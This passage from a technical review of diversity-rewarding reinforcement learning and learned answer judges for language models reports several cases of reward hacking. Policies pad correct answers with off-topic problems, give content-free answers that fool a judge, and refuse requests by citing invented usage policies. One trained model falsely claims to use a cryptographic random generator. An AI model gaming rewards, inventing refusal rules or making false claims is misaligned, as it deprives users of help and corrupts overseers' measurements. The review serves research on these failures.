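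The correctness check limits the damage, because an unusual but wrong solution still earns zero reward. A policy that exploits false splits would therefore tend to produce correct solutions that differ only superficially. Its ordinary accuracy might not fall at all, but its pass@*k* would not improve as hoped.

### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

The best-known measurements of what happens when a policy exploits a learned judge come from reward models, which give a single response a numerical score for quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's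 gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. With *d* as its square root, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

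The first curve is for *best-of-n*, which samples *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. Each method has its own α, which sets the early gain, and its own β, which sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower the score. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

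Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

Independent random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus normally distributed noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

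$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, the policy gets half of what the proxy promises, but its gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. This resembles the contrast between random and triggerable errors in a checker.

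DARLING's judge is also a small model that learned from a larger one's labels, and its policy also moves away from the solutions in its training data. But there are three differences that make the exact curves a poor guide:

- A reward model's score can keep rising, while DARLING's reward stops at 1 and no longer moves the policy once every rollout earns that.
- A reward model judges each response alone. An equivalence judge compares it with a reference or with other rollouts, so an error in one text pays only in combination with another text.
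- DARLING's separate correctness check has no counterpart in the experiment.

Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used lists of grading criteria to reward medical answers. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

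A flawed proxy does not always produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds a constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Random false splits similarly add *s* to every expected diversity score, but they also add noise and lower *J*.

### Judge against oracle, and oracle against intention

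Gao and colleagues' gold model was correct by definition, so their experiment covers only the gap between a proxy and its labels. They note that a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, could cause overoptimisation of its own. For an equivalence judge, the total is

$$r_{\text{judge}} - r_{\text{intended}} = (r_{\text{judge}} - r_{\text{oracle}}) + (r_{\text{oracle}} - r_{\text{intended}})$$

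More labels from the same oracle can shrink only the first bracket. If the judge's errors depend only on the oracle's label, its *J* against people is its *J* against the oracle multiplied by the oracle's *J* against people. In the balanced case, with an oracle that matches people on 80% of pairs and has equal error rates, the judge's *J* against people is 0.78 × 0.6, or 0.47. Even a perfect copy of the oracle would reach only 0.6.

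Even the first gap closes slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama-3.3 family and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, a pairing close to DARLING's. They derived an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

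*M* is the number of labelled comparisons, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of gold scores, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit implies that *K* should grow only with the logarithm of *M*. Beyond that, a larger *K* does not raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments. The best gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, but *M* and its square root fitted much worse.

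In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed both gaps. Their oracle, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges on the scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out reasoning learned from the oracle. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in their agreement with the oracle on a fixed test. But the oracle's scores for policies trained with the direct judges followed the familiar rise and fall, while its scores for policies trained with the reasoning judges stayed high.

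The policies with high scores had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash this way on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the usual judge. New labels from the oracle, gpt-oss-120b, would not have corrected the error, because the oracle also gave these refusals high scores.

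## Training experiments that reward responses for differing from one another

A policy that earns more for being different can look for new methods or for new ways of writing up an old one. Algebra can't predict which it will find first. The DARLING experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to testing this with a learned judge. Each response *y*ᵢ receives the reward

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

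where *r* is its quality, Div is its average distance from the other responses, and Norm scales that distance to lie between 0 and 1.

For example, a model might write eight solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Six factor the left side, and two of those six make a sign error. One applies the quadratic formula correctly, and one sketches a graph and reads off the wrong roots. Each solution that factors differs from two of the other seven, so its diversity is 2/7, or 0.29. The formula and graph solutions each have a diversity of 1. If the scaling leaves these numbers unchanged, the four correct factorings each get a reward of 0.29, the formula solution gets 1, and the three wrong solutions get 0. DARLING subtracts the average, 0.27, without dividing by the standard deviation. The formula solution then has an advantage of +0.73, and each correct factoring has +0.02, which hardly changes its probability.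 If correctness were the only reward, all five correct solutions would have an advantage of +0.375.

The product has stranger effects when all or nearly all of the solutions use the same method. If all eight solutions are correct and seven of them factor, those seven get −0.11 each, so training makes a correct solution less likely because it is common. If all eight factor, every diversity is 0, so a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one and the policy learns nothing from the problem. In that case, the small reward that random false splits give to correct solutions helps.

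### DARLING in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, once with plain GRPO and once with DARLING, and tested them on four sets of competition problems. On average, DARLING beat GRPO in pass@128 by 7.62 points for the 4B model and 10.16 for the 14B model. They report average pass@1 gains of 3.51 points for the 4B model and 1.90 for the 14B model. The 1.90 looks like a mistake, because their scores for the 14B model on the four benchmarks give an average gain of 3.90.

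| Pass@128, in % | 4B untrained | 4B GRPO | 4B DARLING | 14B untrained | 14B GRPO | 14B DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 47.4 | 53.3 | 62.3 | 53.9 | 60.6 | 71.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (30 problems) | 27.1 | 26.7 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 50.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 (30 problems) | 55.1 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 73.5 | 82.5 |
| OlympiadBench (675 problems) | 71.1 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
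| Average | 50.2 | 53.4 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 70.2 |

On OlympiadBench, plain GRPO left both models slightly worse at pass@128 than they had been before training. DARLING improved on the untrained model everywhere.

The averages give three sets of 30 problems the same weight as one set of 675. A gain of 12.5 points on HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT, amounts to about four problems. On OlympiadBench, where chance matters much less, the gains were 4.0 and 4.9 points. Li and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Still, DARLING scored higher on every benchmark at both model sizes, in pass@1 as well as pass@128. The researchers say they chose benchmarks that appeared at about the same time as Qwen3, so that the models would not have seen the problems. OlympiadBench is older, from 2024, but any leak would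 have helped both methods.

Pass@k depends only on whether the final answers are correct, not on the equivalence judge. If the policy had only learned to reword its usual solution, there would have been no obvious reason for pass@128 to rise. But the rise doesn't show that the policy tries more methods, because it could also come from carrying out one method better on hard problems. Li and colleagues don't report how many methods their trained models used in mathematics.

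### DARLING on open-ended prompts

For prompts with no correct answer, Li and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and used the ModernBERT judge to score diversity. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares responses with GPT-4-turbo's, and on EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges creative writing. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses.

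| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, untrained | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Plain GRPO reduced the variety of the 8B model's responses by more than half. DARLING made the 8B model's responses slightly more varied than before training, and the 70B model's much more varied. For the 8B model, two other methods produced results between those of plain GRPO and DARLING. DivPO, which trains on pairs of a varied good response and a repetitive bad one, reached 4.34 distinct responses. A version of GRPO that gives larger rewards for responses to which the policy assigned low probability reached 3.53.

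NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses isn't independent of DARLING's reward, because NoveltyBench's DeBERTa classifier and DARLING's ModernBERT judge were trained on the same 1,000 human-labelled pairs. If both networks learned the same error from those labels, a policy that exploited it in training would also score well on NoveltyBench. The networks differ in design and maximum input length, so they probably don't share all their mistakes, but no one has measured the overlap.

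Other measures give some support. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the 8B model's responses rose from 92.8% with GRPO to 96.0% with DARLING. This measure uses no classifier, but it captures differences in wording rather than meaning. On EQ-Bench, the DARLING-trained model's strongest criteria relative to similarly rated models were "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche". Claude, the EQ-Bench judge, had no part in training, so this result doesn't depend on the labelled pairs.

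### Three changes to the reward

On the 8B model, Li and colleagues tried adding DARLING's two rewards instead of multiplying them, replacing the judge with a measure of word sequences, and restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
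| Quality only | no | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × word sequences | yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × word sequences | no | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × judge | yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × judge (DARLING) | no | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Quality + judge | each part standardised before adding | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |

The judge increased the number of distinct responses much more without the division, which magnifies small and noisy differences between rewards. The count rose from 2.28 to 5.49 without the division, and from 2.08 to 3.35 with it.

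The GRPO baseline in the earlier table divides by the standard deviation, but DARLING doesn't. Against GRPO without the division, DARLING's lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6 on AlpacaEval, and from 7.7 points to 0.7 on Arena-Hard, which is well inside the margin of error. The variety is therefore due to the judge, but most of the apparent gain in quality on these two tests came from dropping the division, which has nothing to do with diversity.

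In mathematics, plain GRPO averaged 53.4% in pass@128 with or without the division, so the gains there can't be an artefact of removing it. But Li and colleagues tested this only with rewards of 0 and 1. DARLING's reward in mathematics takes many values and includes the judge's errors, and they argue that the division should harm this sort of reward.

Adding the two parts of the reward and multiplying them gave similar results. The researchers prefer multiplying because it needs no weight to balance the parts. They compared the two methods only on open-ended prompts. The choice should matter more in mathematics, where only adding can reward a wrong answer for being unusual.

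The word-sequence reward measures the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other responses. On open-ended prompts, it matched the judge in quality. Training with the judge clearly did better only in the number of distinct responses, the one measure that isn't independent of the judge. The evidence for the judge is stronger in mathematics, where the 4B model trained with the word-sequence reward reached 22.5% in pass@1 and 54.5% in pass@128, compared with 26.9% and 61.0% for DARLING. Its pass@1 was also slightly lower than that of plain GRPO.

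### Weighting each solution by how rare its method is

Uniqueness-Aware RL, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps GRPO's standard advantage and divides it by the size of the group that a solution belongs to:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\,\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of solutions that use the same method as solution *i*, including itself, and α sets the strength of the effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The judge is a larger model from the policy's family: Qwen2.5-72B for a 7B policy, Qwen3-32B for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-32B for OLMo-3-7B. It writes out its grouping in prose, which an OpenAI model converts into labels.

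The weight also applies to wrong solutions, so a failed attempt at a new method is penalised more than a failed attempt at the usual one. In the earlier group of eight, at α = 1, the two solutions with sign errors get an advantage of −0.22 each because they share their method with four correct solutions. The failed graphing solution gets the full −1.29, a penalty six times as large. When all eight solutions are correct, every standard advantage is zero, so the weights have no effect, but DARLING would still favour the rare method.

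Hu and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems from MATH, 7,000 physics questions and 3,000 medical cases. They summarise results by the area under the pass@*k* curve, which is roughly the average of pass@*k* over every *k* up to some limit. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 64.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
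| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The gains are substantial in mathematics and small in physics and medicine. The trained model's lead over the untrained one on Humanity's Last Exam disappears with a limit of 256, where both score 0.291. On Qwen3-8B, the method also beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed to keep the policy from becoming too predictable, by 0.217 to 0.201 on the same exam and by 0.365 to 0.361 in physics. All of these scores come from comparing final answers, so the judge can't inflate them.

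To check directly for new methods, the researchers also collected published solution methods for 20 AIME problems, usually from three to five write-ups per problem. They then counted by hand how many of these methods appeared among each model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained and untrained models tied on 16 problems, and the trained model found more methods on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, including a rare one based on symmedians, while the untrained model found two. On a counting problem, the trained model found three of the four known methods and the untrained model found one.

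This is the most direct evidence that training against a judge can teach a policy new methods, and it doesn't rely on the judge. But it is weak, because if each of the four differences were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one one time in eight. The comparison is also with the untrained model, so it can't separate the effect of the uniqueness weights from that of reinforcement learning in general. The same count for the GRPO model would have been more useful.

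Hu and colleagues also report that the policy's next-token choices stayed less predictable than under GRPO. This is weak evidence that its methods stayed varied, because, as they argue themselves, a policy can vary its tokens without varying its methods.

### Rewarding sets of solutions

Poly-EPO, by Orney and colleagues, scores whole sets of responses. A set of *n* responses earns its average reward multiplied by its variety:

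$$f(y_1, \ldots, y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\right) \times \frac{\text{number of different methods in the set}}{n}$$

In the mathematics experiments, the policy generates eight solutions per problem, and the algorithm forms all 70 possible sets of four. A solution's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. The algorithm queries the judge only once per problem, to group the eight solutions. Scoring the 70 sets then takes only simple arithmetic.

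The table compares the methods on the same eight solutions. The columns have different scales, so only the signs and the ratios within a column are comparable.

| Solution | Correctness only | DARLING | Uniqueness-Aware RL, α = 1 | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factoring (four) | +0.375 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.004 |
| Correct use of the formula | +0.375 | +0.73 | +0.77 | +0.094 |
| Factoring with a sign error (two) | −0.625 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.067 |
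| Graph with wrong roots | −0.625 | −0.27 | −1.29 | +0.022 |

All three diversity methods favour the correct formula solution, but they handle the failed graph differently. DARLING treats it like any other wrong answer, Uniqueness-Aware RL penalises it most heavily, and Poly-EPO makes it more probable because sets that contain it are more varied.

Orney and colleagues want this last effect. A policy may need many failed attempts before it can carry out a new method, and it won't make them if each failure makes the method less probable. They object to multiplying each response's quality by its diversity, as DARLING does, partly because a wrong answer then gets no reward, however promising its method.

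The rest of the objection is about how accuracy and variety combine. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. A Poly-EPO advantage therefore includes a term for whether a solution helps make sets that are both accurate and varied. That term is missing when each response is rewarded only for the product of its own accuracy and variety.

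Adding a diversity bonus doesn't solve the problem either, according to their analysis. Let *p* be the policy's success rate on a problem, λ the weight of the bonus and *d* a response's diversity, between 0 and 1. A wrong response then gets a positive advantage only if

$$d > \frac{p}{\lambda} + \text{mean}(d)$$

With λ = 0.5, the right side exceeds 1 once the success rate rises above one half, so no wrong response can qualify and the incentive to explore disappears.

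Orney and colleagues' argument about credit for wrong answers is algebraically sound, but it's less clear that it matters in practice, because most wrong answers that are unusual probably contain nothing worth rewarding. The experiments don't settle this, because they compare the method only with plain GRPO and GRPO with an added bonus, not with a version that multiplies the rewards response by response.

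Poly-EPO trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Polaris-53k, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. On six benchmarks, its pass@*k* improved more with additional attempts than either baseline's, with reported gains of up to 20%. Both baselines fell behind the model before this training from as few as 32 attempts. Majority voting was at least as accurate with Poly-EPO, even though the winning answer received a smaller share of the votes. None of these measures uses the judge. However, some of the difference may come from how the loss is averaged, because the GRPO baseline divides by each response's own length and Poly-EPO divides by a fixed maximum.

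The evidence on the number of methods is less independent, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct counted the methods and was also the judge whose groupings Poly-EPO rewarded. During training, the average number of methods among the correct solutions rose steadily with Poly-EPO, stayed flat with the added bonus and fell with plain GRPO after about 200 steps. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's false splits would produce the same rise.

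Orney and colleagues also checked for diversity without a judge, by sampling eight solutions to a test problem and recording where the texts first diverged. Poly-EPO's solutions diverged much earlier than GRPO's. Solutions that diverge early may still use the same method, but those that share a long opening have less room to differ in method.

A toy task avoids this difficulty. A 1.7B policy had to find any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and two answers counted as different if the numbers differed. GRPO settled on a single type of success. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many distinct successes, both on this task and on a multiplication task where a judge grouped the responses. The equation result shows that a set reward can maintain variety when the meaning of "different" is clear, but not that a 4B judge recognises different methods of proof.

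### Text that only looks different

Several of these projects caught their policies earning diversity rewards without producing useful variety.

Li and colleagues found that when they used the word-sequence reward in mathematics, the policy often switched languages or appended comments on the problem. In their example, the model gives its boxed answer and then adds sections on what it found tough, what it learned and how it would rate the problem's difficulty. Each of these sentences adds word sequences that no other response contains. Only correct responses received the reward, but this didn't prevent the hacking, because the checker checks only the final answer and the policy could solve the problem before padding the response.

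Embeddings are open to the same trick. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, developed DQO, which adds to the total quality of *k* responses a bonus of

$$\alpha \log \det(L + I)$$

where *L* is the table of similarities between the responses' embeddings, *I* is the identity matrix and α is the weight of the bonus. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more independent directions. For two responses with cosine similarity *c* it is 4 − *c*², so it rises from 3 for identical embeddings to 4 for unrelated ones.

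Chen and colleagues chose a determinant because a policy can exploit an average of pairwise distances. If half of the embeddings point one way and half the opposite way, the average cosine distance is at its maximum even though there are only two kinds of response. When they asked each model 100 times for a city to visit, one trained with plain GRPO recommended Tokyo 97 times. A model trained on average distance named four cities, and 85 of its answers were New Orleans or Asheville. The model trained with the determinant named eleven cities. DARLING also averages pairwise distances, but its judge scores each pair as either 0 or 1, which removes most of this weakness. Eight responses split evenly between two groups have an average distance of 0.57, compared with 1 for eight responses that all differ.

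The determinant didn't stop the policy from padding its responses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward for the correct final answer, the policy correctly calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins and then added an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the bonus by the similarity between response and prompt, so that off-topic text would earn less. The policy then padded with text closer to the prompt. After correctly adding up Bobby's lunch breaks, it added a new problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog.

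A reward model that scores the whole response did stop the padding. With it, DQO solved 76.3% of problems on one attempt and 91.2% within ten, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO. But policies can exploit reward models too, which is why Li and colleagues relied less on NoveltyBench's quality score. Even with the reward model, accuracy on one attempt fell to 63.5% when Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the diversity bonus and cut the identity matrix to a tenth, which makes the bonus far more sensitive to similar responses.

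Orney and colleagues saw policies guess the answer without any working or write unintelligible text. Their judge puts such responses in a separate "cluster 100", which doesn't count as a method. If gibberish replaced the failed graph in the group of eight, it would get an advantage of −0.045, instead of the +0.022 it would get without this rule. A method that rewards unusual wrong answers needs a rule like this. The rule works only if the judge detects such responses, and Orney and colleagues list hacking of the judge among the limitations of their approach. They don't report a run without the rule, so its benefit is unmeasured.

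### Capping the bonus

A different safeguard is to limit how much diversity can earn. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, pay a bonus only to correct responses and cap it:

$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + \lambda \min(d_i, \sigma) \quad \text{if } r_i = 1$$

The diversity score *d*ᵢ is the average of a response's embedding distance from the others and the share of its formulas that no other response contains. The formula share follows earlier work, including DIVER, a 2025 method that also rewards variety between whole solutions. DSDR adds a second component, which keeps the policy's token choices less predictable in correct solutions, especially distinctive ones.

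Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so the diversity bonus can't exceed a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. This cap keeps diversity from outweighing correctness in groups with both correct and incorrect responses. It offers little protection against hacking when all eight responses are correct, which is also when rewording is safest. In those groups only the bonuses differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Wan and colleagues keep, scales the differences up to the size of ordinary advantages. If seven responses earn the same bonus and one earns slightly more, that one gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, however small the gap, unless it is negligible next to the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation.

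DSDR improved accuracy. Qwen3-4B trained with DSDR averaged 46.8% over 16 attempts and five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% when trained with GRPO and 40.2% with DAPO. DSDR without the diversity bonus gave 43.8%. GPT-5.2, which played no part in training, also rated DSDR models' responses as more varied than DAPO models'. The ablations reported with these results remove the whole bonus or the second component, so they don't show what the cap contributes.

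| Diversity reward | Hacking observed | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences (Li and colleagues) | comments after the answer, other languages | reward for correct responses only | hacking continued |
| Embedding determinant (Chen and colleagues) | unrelated problems after the answer | weighting by similarity to the prompt | the additions became related to the prompt |
| Embedding determinant (Chen and colleagues) | the same | reward model over the whole response | no padding observed |
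| Groups from a prompted model (Orney and colleagues) | bare guesses, gibberish | separate group that earns no diversity | no run without it reported |
| Embeddings and formulas (Wan and colleagues) | none reported | correct responses only, capped bonus | cap not tested by itself |

### Hacking of the learned judge itself

Of these five projects, only DARLING trains a policy against a learned equivalence classifier, and Li and colleagues don't report testing whether the policy learned to exploit it. Their examples of hacking all come from the word-sequence reward. The mathematics judge evaluates the whole solution, but the correctness check covers only the final answer, so the policy could exploit the same gap that the other policies did. The judge was trained on complete solutions from eight models, and probably few of those end with an essay about the problem, so it could easily treat such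 an ending as a sign of a different method.

In mathematics, the pass@128 results make it unlikely that DARLING's policy hacked the reward mainly by padding its responses. Such a policy should have scored like the word-sequence policy, which gained one point over GRPO in pass@128 but lost one in pass@1, whereas DARLING gained in both. The results are still consistent with a milder form of hacking, in which the policy finds some new methods but also makes superficial changes to some old ones.

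The open-ended examples leave more room for doubt. Asked four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked 53 every time. After DARLING training it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, each with a paragraph about randomness. Three of the four paragraphs say that the number came from a cryptographically strong generator, which is almost certainly false. Li and colleagues count the varied explanations as a strength. But a user who wanted a number gains nothing from a second 53 with a different explanation, and by NoveltyBench's standard those two responses are the same. If the judge scored them as different, it rewarded the policy for a false difference. Running the classifier on that pair would show whether this happened here, and having people label a few hundred pairs from the trained policies would show whether it happens more generally.

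## Training experiments that reward responses for matching a reference answer

DARLING uses a rule-based checker to decide whether a final answer is correct, as much training on mathematics does. Researchers back up or replace such checkers with learned judges mainly because rules reject many correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). Almost all the mathematics answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 92–95% of the correct answers to problems from MATH, 78–88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 collection, and 35–58% on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

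Rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve. Hugging Face's checker, Math-Verify, accepted a smaller share of correct answers from reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that rules tend to misjudge answers to the complex problems that only strong models can solve.

*TinyV* measures how these rejections affect training. Two large language models regraded 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected, and they agreed that 38.5% were correct. The same checker then supplied the rewards in a GRPO run, where it wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts. Early in that run, the checker rejected every rollout for half of the problems, while the language models rejected every rollout for 35%. The policy had solved the 15% of problems that make up the difference at least once each, but it learned nothing from them because all their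 rewards were zero.

### How much a learned judge adds

The usual remedy is a hybrid in which a learned judge rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects. The table gives average benchmark scores for policies trained with the rule alone and with the hybrid, except in the last row, which gives scores on a single science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

| Policy and training problems | Judge behind the rule | Rule alone | Hybrid |
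|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | General-Verifier | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork-OR1 | General-Verifier | 58.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebInstruct-Verified | General-Verifier | 41.4% | 45.0% |

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reply "True" or "False" without reasoning first. Half of its 159,000 fine-tuning examples are correct answers. Using it adds about 6% to the cost of training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a general reasoning model that was not trained as a judge. It writes out its reasoning and adds 25.7% to the training time. General-Verifier is the learned judge from *General-Reasoner*.

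All the gains are between 1.9 and 3.6 points, whereas training on DeepScaleR with the rule alone raised Qwen2.5-7B by 14 points, from 41.0% to 55.0%. TinyV's gains also come largely from one benchmark of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The two policies gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that benchmark, but only 0.2 and 1.6 points on average on the other three. Those three may understate the benefit because the rule-based checker also graded the final test, so a correct answer in an unusual form still counted as wrong.

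Large improvements in a judge's offline accuracy led to only small improvements in the trained policies. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on labels from GPT-4o. People corrected these labels where GPT-4o's two rounds of verdicts disagreed and on the harder mathematics. Every model in the family was more than 95% accurate overall, including on a test drawn from seven benchmarks that had supplied no training data. But Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than those trained with Math-Verify.

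Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge did not produce a better policy. Among the correct DeepScaleR answers that the rule had rejected, the untrained reasoning model accepted 50% and General-Verifier accepted 80%. General-Verifier also made fewer false matches. Yet the policy trained with General-Verifier finished 0.3 points behind the one trained with the untrained reasoning model.

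One reason is that the rule wrongly rejects few correct answers. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify by itself accepts 93.5% of correct answers. Adding the untrained model raises this to 96.8%, and adding General-Verifier raises it to 98.7%, so a big gap between the two judges on the answers Math-Verify rejects becomes about two points overall. False splits also mostly slow learning, and a policy can adapt to them. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answer in the LaTeX box that Math-Verify looks for, after which the rule made fewer mistakes without a judge.

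### A more accurate judge that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the untrained reasoning model by fine-tuning it on its own judgments. They labelled answers to 1,000 problems with GPT-4o, had the model judge each answer eight times, and trained it on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rule rejected, averaged over four datasets, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

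They then used it as the second stage of a hybrid. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems as an independent check on the reward. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the two rewards stayed close. Then the training reward jumped, and GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to give *content-free answers*, which the judge accepted even though they made no attempt at the problem.

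| Training problems | Rule alone | Hybrid with the fine-tuned judge | Rewards diverge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0% | 55.6% | about 450 steps |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 55.5% | about 400 steps |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4% | 35.9% | about 200 steps |

These scores are from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate how much performance had fallen by the end of training. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4%.

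Running a rule before the judge gave no protection against content-free answers. The rule rejects them, but the hybrid then sends every rejected answer to the judge. Adding a second stage that sees only the rule's rejections can reduce false splits, but it can never reduce false matches.

Huang and colleagues tested which judges were vulnerable by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of content-free answer. Judges that write out reasoning before the verdict accepted many of these answers. One model that had not been fine-tuned for judging accepted 77.9% of the answers of one kind. Across the six kinds reported in most detail, the fine-tuned judge accepted up to 35.0% of the answers of a single kind. It was more accurate on real answers than before fine-tuning, but it accepted more content-free answers of five of those six kinds. Larger size helped only partly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average,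 while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

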